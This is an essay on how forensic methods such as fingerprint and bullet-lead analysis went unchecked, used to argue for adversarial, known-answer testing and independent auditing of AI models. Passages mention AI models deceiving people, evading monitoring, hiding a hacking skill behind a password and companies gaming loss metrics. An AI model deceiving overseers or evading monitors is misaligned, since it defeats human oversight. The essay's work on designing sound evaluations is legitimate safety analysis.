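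American fingerprint examiners don't need a fixed number of matching points to declare a match. According to the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), they keep the threshold subjective on purpose, so they can consider how clear the points are as well as how many there are. DNA analysts know in advance which sites to compare and how common each variant is, but fingerprint examiners choose the features after seeing both prints, and nobody has worked out how common those features are.

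Courts accepted fingerprint evidence mainly because fingerprints seemed unique and permanent. But even if no two fingers are identical, an examiner can mistake a smudged partial print from one for a print from another. The *Frye* test, which asked whether specialists in the field generally accepted a method, did little to expose this risk because those specialists were mostly fingerprint examiners. Mistakes also rarely came to light, because a conviction seemed to confirm the match.

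In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia, Louis Pollak, ruled that the FBI's fingerprint matching did not meet the *Daubert* standard. CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006) recounts that he reversed himself within ten weeks, partly because he had seen no evidence that FBI examiners made too many errors. The examiners did well on the bureau's own proficiency tests, but a former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the tests were so easy his experts would "fall about laughing." In April 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the FBI's procedures in another case, a week before the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield.

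### The fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates. On 19 March an examiner matched the print to one of them, a lawyer in Oregon named Mayfield. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, but it found nothing that linked him to the bombings.

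On 13 April the FBI heard that the Spanish police had compared the prints with a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why, its examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". After the arrest on 6 May, the court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's own lawyers had selected. On 19 May Moses agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family, according to a follow-up by the Justice Department's Inspector General.

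Four experienced examiners had agreed on the wrong man. The Office of the Inspector General published its inquiry into the causes in 2006. One was bad luck, because as many as ten points in the latent print were consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely, because it looked through the prints of more than 47 million people and listed the closest matches even if the right person wasn't among them. A fingerprint examiner who had investigated complaints for a professional body told the Office that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, and that all but one began with a computer search.

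The examiners also reasoned backwards. After they found ten similarities, they began to see other features of Mayfield's print in the blurred one. The first examiner marked five points that did not exist on Daoud's finger, and he had entered none of them into the computer before he saw Mayfield's print. The whole upper left part of the blurred print didn't fit Mayfield's, so the examiners decided that it came from a separate touch. Each such explanation was plausible, but the examiners needed too many of them.

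The inquiry rejected the FBI's early claim that a poor digital image was to blame. It also found that the examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but had learned it by the time the Spanish police disagreed. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

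The inquiry was reluctant to blame the FBI's practice of telling the second examiner what the first had concluded, because Moses had no colleagues to please and still made the same mistake. But he too knew the FBI's answer before he started. He later said that after he found eight matching points, his mind shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

### Measuring the examiners

Psychologists soon tested how much the result examiners expect affects their judgment. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) studied five experienced examiners who had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the next year. The researchers secretly retrieved a pair of prints that each examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then gave each examiner that pair, said it was the one the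 FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a fresh opinion based only on the prints.

Only one of the five repeated the original decision. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one could not decide. Two other experts who knew nothing of the experiment had confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and examiners rarely hear anything as misleading as that story. The study also had no comparison group that saw the old prints without the story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. When other researchers retested examiners after several months, they repeated only 30 percent of their earlier misses. Still, Dror and colleagues showed that outside information can affect an expert's opinion of a print.

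*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), the first large study of accuracy, came out five years later. Two of its four authors worked for the FBI. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs whose true sources the researchers knew. They took the non-matching pairs from difficult comparisons suggested by the FBI's computer, much like the one that misled the examiners in Mayfield's case.

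Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1 percent. They missed a true match 7.5 percent of the time. Eighty-five percent of them made at least one such miss, although 65 percent had said they knew of no one they had wrongly excluded since their training. The examiners knew they were taking part in a study and most were volunteers, which may have made examiners look more accurate than they usually are. But the study left out verification and other checks that laboratories use to catch mistakes.

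Even a rate of 0.1 percent adds up when a computer supplies a list of names. Suppose it lists 20 candidates and the person who left the print is not among them. The chance that an examiner who compares all 20 will wrongly match at least one is

*1 − (1 − 6/4,083)²⁰ = about 2.9 percent*

This treats the 20 comparisons as independent and leaves out the second examiner. In the study, no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's conclusion would probably have caught all six. Mayfield's case shows that examiners can make the same mistake when the prints are unusually similar and everyone knows the expected answer.

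### Two reports and their critics

In 2009 the National Academies published the review that Judge Harry Edwards had helped to lead. It concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". In *Statement of Kenneth E. Melson* (Melson, 2009), the Justice Department told Congress that it welcomed the report and found many of its proposals useful. But Congress never created the independent forensic science institute that the report recommended, and in 2017 the department let a national commission on forensic science expire.

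The 2016 report from President Obama's science advisers, known as PCAST, was harder to welcome because it judged methods one by one. The advisers argued that a method that depends on human judgement can only be tested as a "black box", by giving many examiners test cases with known answers and counting their errors. They said that experience, certificates and agreement among practitioners could not replace such testing. By this standard, bite-mark comparison failed badly, and firearms comparison fell short because it had only one suitably designed study.

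Fingerprint comparison passed the report's review, with a warning that its error rate was probably higher than many jurors expected. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* quotes the report's estimates that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, based on the FBI's study, or 1 in 18, based on another laboratory's.

PCAST's first figure came from the six errors that Ulery and colleagues counted in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 605, excluding inconclusive answers. Because a count that low might have been luck, PCAST gave the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The second figure came from a Miami study with 42 false matches, 35 of which looked like clerical errors. Examiners found it absurd to tell a jury that they were wrong 1 time in 18, especially as no false match in that study survived a second examiner's check. PCAST's defenders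 could answer that clerical errors also put innocent people in prison.

The FBI called the report "erroneous" and "overbroad", according to The Intercept, and complained that the advisers had ignored many published studies. Prosecutors objected that scientists were taking over a decision that belonged to judges. PCAST (2017) responded in an addendum that it had asked the Justice Department for the missing studies, and the department had none to add. Four years later, the department still rejected the report's central argument. It maintained that other kinds of research could also validate a method and that an average error rate reveals little about a particular examiner.

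### Why judges kept admitting the evidence

Almost every earlier court has admitted fingerprint evidence, so a trial judge who excludes it risks a reversal on appeal. Exclusion would also deprive prosecutors of a tool they use constantly and give many prisoners a reason to reopen their cases. *Daubert* lets the judge avoid these problems by admitting the evidence and leaving its weaknesses to cross-examination.

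Few people had both the means and a reason to challenge the science behind fingerprint evidence in court. Most defendants cannot pay for a scientific study, and most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas before anyone challenges an expert. Castro's lawyers could turn to leading geneticists to challenge DNA evidence, but no comparable group of university scientists studied fingerprints, and the people who knew most about fingerprints worked mainly for the police.

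The evidence was also fairly good. When researchers measured its accuracy, they found that false matches were uncommon, so keeping fingerprints in court was a reasonable decision. But judges made that decision long before they had the measurements, and they had accepted microscopic hair comparison in much the same way.

Hair comparison turned out much worse. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11 percent of the matches were between hairs from different people. After several men convicted partly on such evidence proved their innocence, the Justice Department and the FBI began a review of old testimony. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* gives the first results, from April 2015. Examiners had made erroneous statements that helped the prosecution in 257 of 268 trials (96 percent), and had made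 errors in 33 of the 35 cases that ended in death sentences. *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, adds that 26 of the 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or reports.

The hair examiners had mostly overstated what a match meant. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) reports that some implied a hair could have come from only one person, and others attached a probability to the match. Nobody could calculate that probability, because no database records how common different kinds of hair are. An overstatement does not prove that a defendant was innocent, and *FBI hair analysis problems* (2015) reports that the FBI still regarded hair comparison as valid when used alongside DNA testing. But DNA gave investigators an independent way to check the examiners' conclusions, which they seldom have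 for fingerprints.

### A stricter rule and the firearms cases

An amendment to Rule 702, which governs expert evidence in federal courts, took effect on 1 December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable use of the method. This was already the law in theory, but many judges had left such questions to juries. The committee that wrote the amendment also said that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective.

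The criticism has affected firearms examiners most. They compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases and, like fingerprint examiners, use their judgement to decide whether the marks agree well enough. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court overturned a murder conviction by four votes to three because an examiner had told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The court would have let him say only that the marks were consistent with that gun. In 2025 an Oregon appeals court went further and held that the state had not shown the method to be scientifically valid. Federal courts have mostly continued to admit firearms evidence, sometimes limiting how strongly experts may state their conclusions.

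Critics of the firearms studies complain that examiners often answered "inconclusive", which the researchers did not count as an error even when the right answer was available. An examiner could therefore score well by avoiding difficult comparisons, whereas in a murder trial an inconclusive answer would leave the prosecution with no evidence from the comparison.

### The test that the FBI gave up

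The FBI did abandon one method, the chemical comparison of bullet lead. When investigators had no gun, or a bullet was too damaged to show clear marks, FBI chemists measured small amounts of elements such as arsenic, antimony and copper in the lead. If a bullet from the victim had the same composition as bullets from a suspect's home, the chemists testified that the bullets probably had the same source.

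In 1997 an FBI witness told a New Jersey jury that bullet fragments from a murdered coin dealer and bullets from Michael Behn's home came from the same box, or from boxes made on the same day. The jury convicted Behn. *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005) reports that Behn's sister, who taught criminology, spent years looking for someone who could check this claim before she reached William Tobin, the FBI's retired chief metallurgist. Tobin and three other scientists concluded in 2002 that a match showed only that two bullets could have come from the same source.

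The FBI asked for an outside review of its method for matching bullets by the chemistry of their lead, and did not choose the reviewers. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that the chemical measurements were sound and the instruments the best available. But one batch of molten lead could produce from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, and a single box could contain bullets from as many as 14 batches. The FBI estimated that its procedure would wrongly match two bullets of different composition only once in 2,500 comparisons. That estimate covered measurement error but left out what could be millions of other bullets with the same composition.

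An appeals court threw out Behn's conviction in March 2005, and the FBI permanently ended the test that September. LeBeau (2013) explains in *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* that the laboratory had already carried out the review's recommendations and tested a revised method. It stopped anyway because the recommended statistics conflicted, nobody knew how bullets were distributed around the country, and journalists were calling the test "junk science". The FBI maintained that the method's foundation was valid. When it later reviewed 232 transcripts, it judged the testimony inappropriate in 150.

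| Method | Who used it | What critics found | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Police laboratories everywhere | False matches are uncommon, but claims of certainty are wrong | Courts still admit it |
| Firearms | Many police laboratories | Too few good studies | Most courts admit it, and some limit it |
| Hair | The FBI and state laboratories | DNA showed that 11 percent of the FBI's rechecked matches were wrong | DNA testing largely replaced it |
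| Bullet lead | Only the FBI | Good measurements, unsupported conclusions | The FBI stopped in 2005 |

Bullet-lead analysis was weaker evidence than fingerprints, and it was also much easier to give up. The FBI had used it in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, fewer than a fifth of which used the results at trial (FBI 2007), and a single laboratory could end the practice. Comparing it with fingerprints therefore can't show whether the quality of the evidence or the difficulty of giving it up mattered more. Firearms comparison is a more useful case because its scientific support in 2016 was much weaker than that for fingerprints, but police across the country depended on it and most courts continued to admit it. This suggests that dependence on a method can protect it even when the science is weak.

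### Which AI evaluations could become entrenched?

A hacking test scored by whether the AI finds a hidden flag is unlikely to have the same problem as fingerprint evidence, because the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Its danger is closer to that of bullet lead analysis, where an accurate measurement made a conclusion it didn't support seem credible.

Judgements that a model is not misaligned have more in common with fingerprint comparison. Experts read transcripts and internal records, weigh them by experience and reach a verdict, and nobody knows how often such verdicts are wrong. An outside reviewer who starts from a company's own risk report is much like the FBI's second examiner, and perhaps like Moses, who was independent but already knew the FBI's conclusion. METR's October review of Anthropic's report shows that reviewers don't automatically accept a company's claims,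 but outsiders can't tell how much knowing the company's rating influenced METR's agreement with it.

Automated searches could also produce false positives. Software that searches millions of transcripts for the ones that most resemble deception will find some striking examples even if none of them involve deception, just as the FBI's computer found Mayfield's similar fingerprint. A reader who already suspects deception may then see intent in an ambiguous sentence.

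AI evaluations have critics with money and expertise, which fingerprint evidence lacked for most of its history. Companies also replace their models so often that particular tests soon become too easy to be useful. A method is most likely to become entrenched when the people who could challenge it all find it convenient. If a clean audit lets a company release its model and lets an official show that somebody checked, neither has much reason to pay for a study of how often clean audits are wrong. Once a law or contract requires the audit, both would also lose something if the study found it unreliable.

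## How could AI evidence be produced so that opponents accept it?

A method that suits everyone can go unchecked for decades, as fingerprint comparison did. Opponents have more reason to check each other's evidence, and a few have agreed to do it together, including American regulators and car makers on air pollution and the American and Soviet governments on nuclear tests. Both arrangements ended the dispute over some questions, though the wider political fights continued.

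### The Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates air pollution, and half from motor vehicle manufacturers. The two sides set it up in 1980 so that neither would have to rely on research the other had paid for. An independent board runs it, and it takes no position on what the rules should be.

In 1993 a Harvard team reported on 8,111 adults it had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, the team found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Death rates closely tracked the level of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. A larger study used the American Cancer Society's records of about half a million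 people and found a 17 percent difference in death rates between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. Critics suspected it had something to hide. Harvard then asked HEI to check the work. HEI took advice from industry, government and outside groups, and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate panel reviewed the team's work.

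Krewski's team compared samples of the computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates. In the Six Cities data it found a programming mistake that had dropped about 1 percent of the follow-up time. It then repeated the calculations, with these results (plausible ranges in brackets):

| Study | Original increase in the death rate | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 26% (8 to 47) | 28% (10 to 48) |
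| American Cancer Society | 17% (9 to 26) | 18% (10 to 27) |

The team also tested whether the link would disappear after adjusting for dozens of other differences between places, such as income and climate. It mostly remained, but it was stronger among people with less education, and in the larger study another pollutant, sulphur dioxide, seemed to account for part of it.

HEI published the reanalysis in 2000. Two years later a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits and refused to make the agency publish the raw data behind every study it used. But the attacks continued, and in 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the data from both studies. The House passed several bills against what supporters called "secret science", but the Senate passed none of them. In January 2021 Trump's EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to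 studies whose data the public couldn't examine. A federal judge threw it out within a month.

The reanalysis made it hard to argue that Harvard had miscalculated. Critics argued instead that nobody should have to trust results they couldn't reproduce, and HEI couldn't answer that objection because it had seen data that the public had not. METR had the same problem this autumn when Anthropic cut the most informative evidence from its assessment. The reanalysis also couldn't settle how much a cleaner city was worth to the people paying for it.

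### Two explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. A decade later the Senate still hadn't approved the treaty, and the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. The accusation rested on distant seismometers. The magnitude they record rises with the size of the explosion, or yield, roughly like this:

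*magnitude = a + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield)*

The value of *a* depends on the test site. The rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the shock, so a Soviet test looked larger from far away than an American test of the same size. If the two values of *a* differed by 0.35 of a unit, an analyst who used Nevada's value would estimate a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 410 kilotons. Seismologists argued for years over the right correction, which Americans could check properly only if they knew the true size of some Soviet explosions.

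In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. The Reagan administration preferred to measure the size of an explosion with a cable buried next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a larger explosion crushes it faster. Soviet officials preferred seismology. The experiment used both methods on both explosions, and the governments also exchanged the yields of some earlier tests.

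In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules based partly on this work, and in September the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

By 1988 both governments wanted an agreement, so the experiment may have given them a respectable way to reach one without changing anyone's mind. It also addressed a narrow question, so opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could still argue that very small tests would go undetected. The US Senate rejected such a ban in 1999.

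### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Both governments signed the terms of their experiment before either bomb went off, which made it harder to object to the method afterwards. Without such terms, a critic can find a new objection after each result, as Linus Pauling did in the dispute over vitamin C and cancer. When the first Mayo Clinic trial found no benefit, he objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy. The clinic ran a second trial on patients who had not, and he objected that they had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. He may have been sincere both times, but nobody had made him say in advance what result would count against his view.

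For AI, opponents would need to agree on a test, the score that matters, and what happens if a model reaches it. The 22 forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did something like the first two when they chose questions that might change their minds, but they had no power to decide what would happen as a result of the answers.

The main objection is that a measure chosen in advance may turn out to be the wrong one, or may stop being a good one once companies have a reason to score well on it. OpenAI's latest proposal has already met this objection.

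### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use a quantity called perplexity to help set common limits. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave a probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

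*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss*

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, where a lower loss is better. This means it gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, on a geometric average. The later GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, which corresponds to about 42 percent.

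Under the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case for such limits on 30 November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought perplexity was a natural measure to build limits around.

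Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki for publishing the figures, published Anthropic's own, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for things like solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

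| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

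The first drawback doesn't make the measure useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the leading ones, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for OpenAI and Anthropic, a perplexity limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once companies had nowhere else to put their effort.

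No one can yet compare the loss of one company's models with that of another's, because each company measures it on its own data and in its own units. A common limit on loss would require a shared set of text that the models haven't seen, held by someone the companies don't control.

Kaplan would add measures of general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Others would rather limit how companies use their computers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose what share of their computing goes into making AI more capable, have an auditor verify it, and then cap it. This requires defining which work counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities”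 for the purpose of pacing?*, think a good definition should still work when companies relabel projects to get around it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They accept that it will sometimes count harmless work because they think missing harmful work would be worse.

Pachocki and Kaplan had a more useful argument than most this year. Their companies both published figures they usually keep secret, and anyone can check whether Kaplan's examples support his point. But both men already wanted to slow AI down under some conditions, and the people who call the danger a hoax did not take part. Each company also now knows roughly where it would stand under a limit on loss, which makes it harder to choose a measure fairly.

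### Testing the testers

Opponents who agree on a test can still argue about how often it is wrong. Physicists used planted signals to answer part of that question, and the FBI's fingerprint study used prints of known origin. AI testers could run similar trials on models with and without a planted skill and publish the error rates.

Estimating how often a team misses a planted skill takes many models. A team that finds the skill in all 20 models it tests could still have a true miss rate of almost 14 percent. It would need 59 successes without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its miss rate is below 5 percent. The main objection is still that a planted skill may not resemble a natural one, so organisers should plant skills in several ways and report the miss rate for each.

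The testers also shouldn't know which answer anyone hopes for. Every examiner who wrongly confirmed the fingerprint match to Brandon Mayfield knew what the FBI had already concluded. An analyst who reads AI transcripts for signs of deception could work without knowing which company made the model, how the company had rated its risk, or whether a transcript came from a suspected incident or ordinary use.

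But some context is necessary, because an agent that deletes a file has done nothing wrong unless somebody told it not to. Forensic scientists have a compromise called sequential unmasking. The examiner records a judgement on the evidence alone, then gets the background in stages and must record any change of mind. An AI analyst could see the user's instructions at the start and the company's rating only at the end.

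### Who investigates and who publishes

HEI had some authority to check the Harvard study because both the regulator and a regulated industry funded HEI. The experts in the Castro case made their joint statement only after the two sides had met. OpenAI chose its own investigators after the July attack, so even readers who respected them had to wonder whom the company had passed over. Opponents in an AI dispute could instead borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side names one member of a panel and those two choose a third.

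Joint selection lets either side stall by rejecting every name. Gyges and the Foundation for Freedom Online distrust METR for opposite reasons, and they might never agree on a replacement. A deadline would help. If the panel had no chair after 30 days, a court or a scientific academy could appoint one. Joint selection also requires somebody to decide who the sides are.

Choosing a good investigator helps little if the investigator has no right to publish. In 1987 a drug company hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well. Her contract let the company block publication, and its new owner did so in 1995, shortly before her article was due to appear in a medical journal. Patients and insurers kept paying for the expensive brand until the article came out in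 1997.

An AI evaluator would therefore need its rights in writing before starting work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-level access among Amodei's principles for legislation. The usual objection to publication is that it could reveal trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Someone employed by neither side could remove such passages, provided that the report states how many were removed and whether they support its conclusions.

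METR's proposal for inquiries into serious incidents is the most detailed plan for access. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would ask what the model did, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause by searching the training data for similar behaviour and perhaps retraining a model without some of that data. They would need to interview staff and, unlike the team that examined the July attack, run all the models themselves. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a quicker one first to establish basic facts.

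American air-crash investigators already work in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board lets the airline and the manufacturer help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but keeps them out of the analysis. The board can't write regulations, and lawyers can't use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so companies are less afraid to talk to it. The drawback is that people who sue an airline must prove the cause of the crash again.

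Investigators should also separate their findings from their recommendations. The committee behind the DNA "ceiling principle" offered courts a cautious compromise, and lawyers took it to mean that scientists doubted the ordinary multiplication method. HEI avoids this problem by leaving recommendations to others. No report can remove every value judgement, but its authors can list the ones they made. However, officials may ignore a finding that comes without advice, so an evaluator could publish the advice later, in a separate document with different authors.

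### A standing panel of scientists

A single study rarely persuades people who can cite a conflicting one. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has many people producing evidence and a few summarising it, but nobody responsible for establishing what scientists agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, to take on that role and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

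Governments and organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's reports, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors argue until they agree, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they report the disagreement using fixed terms for degrees of likelihood. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 percent. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it difficult for them to disown later, although some use the approval process to soften it.

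Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry and that many of its participants work in the industry. Sacks and his allies would surely mention this. The IPCC's record is also partly discouraging, since American politicians have kept fighting about climate change through six of its reports. The reports have been more useful to governments that had already decided to act and needed to know how much to do.

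### Who decides, and for how long?

If opponents still disagree after all this, somebody has to decide. The Clean Air Act gives that job to the head of the EPA and requires a review of the limits on common pollutants every five years. Industry and campaigners therefore know that a decision is coming and they will get another chance to argue their case. Saccharin had no such arrangement for most of its history, and governments reopened the question whenever sugar ran short.

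An AI law could likewise name the person who decides, set a deadline, and list what would reopen the decision, such as a new kind of model or proof that a test had missed something. But that person may belong to one of the sides. Letting a court review the decision helps, though Anthropic's draft bill shows that a court can also become an obstacle.

The rules in force in December 2026 contain parts of this procedure:

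| Rules | Who tests | Who sees the results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | The company, which must disclose what part outsiders played | The public gets a summary, and a state office gets incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
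| New York (RAISE Act) | The company | Much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| United States (federal) | A government centre and independent auditors, if companies agree | The government and the company, with no general duty to publish | Voluntary |

The European rules go furthest, letting the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But a company can comply with the law without signing the code of practice, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

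Federal AI testing in the United States depends on agreements with AI companies. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

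On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behave as intended. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump's endorsement of outside audits is still striking. He could endorse them without conceding anything about extinction, because people who disagree about a danger can still agree to an independent check.

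None of these rules gives a company's critics a say in choosing the testers, or requires known-answer tests. A fixed threshold, like the one in the state laws, can also go out of date quickly. The laws' main duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure meant to catch the most powerful. Faisal reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. California's duty to publish a report before release may therefore not apply to some of the world's most capable models, though from 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

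### An imaginary hacking test

Suppose a law requires companies to test powerful models for hacking ability before release, and lets a regulator approve the details of the test. A safety group wants strict limits and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next model can take over a small company's network unaided. A trade association wants no limits and thinks the chance is 10 percent.

Before anyone has tried the model, the two sides and the regulator sign an agreement. A security firm that both sides accept will build 20 practice networks whose mix of old and new software matches a published survey of real businesses. If the model takes over six or more, only vetted defenders may use it for the first 90 days. Otherwise, the company may release it.

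Each side chooses a team, as the Americans and Soviets each brought their own instruments. The safety group's team tries to get the best performance from the model, while the association's team looks for signs of leaked answers or human help. Both teams get four weeks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to carry out attacks.

The teams first practise on 40 altered copies of an older model, without knowing that half have the hacking skill hidden behind a password and half lack it. They find the skill in 17 of the 20 copies that have it and wrongly report it in one of the others. Using those rates, each side can work out how a result should change its belief:

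| | Before the test | After five or fewer takeovers | After six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | 10% | 2% | 65% |
| Safety group | 60% | 19% | 96% |

The model takes control of seven networks. The association objects that two of the seven ran outdated software, and that without them the score would be five. A referee named in the agreement checks the survey, finds that real businesses run just as much outdated software, and rejects the objection within a week. The association can still doubt the error rates, because one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25 percent. At that rate, its belief should rise only from 10 percent to 27 percent, but it would be unreasonable not to raise it at all.

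The teams publish the score, the method and the practice results, but leave out the instructions for the attacks and make no recommendation. The 90-day restriction begins. Under the agreement, the regulator must reconsider the restriction if new safeguards bring the score below six in a repeat test, or if a comparable model becomes free to download, since the restriction would then protect nobody.

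The association still thinks the drawbacks of a 90-day delay outweigh its benefits. It can make that argument to the legislature, where it belongs, without claiming that the model can't hack.

### Capture, delay and wrong answers

An industry can imitate a procedure like this. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee with respected scientists on its advisory board and promised to find the truth about smoking. Company lawyers later helped choose some of the projects it funded, and the committee spent decades presenting the harm from smoking as an open question. Car makers share the funding of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) with the agency that regulates them, which is a better safeguard than the good character of its scientists. An AI institute funded only by AI companies, or only by foundations that want regulation, would lack that safeguard.

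Delay is harder to avoid. HEI's reanalysis took about three years, and an AI company would have replaced its model several times by then. A company that may release its model while the experts argue has a reason to prolong the argument, as do its opponents if the company must wait. A short deadline limits the delay but weakens the test, as evaluators with only a few days of access have found.

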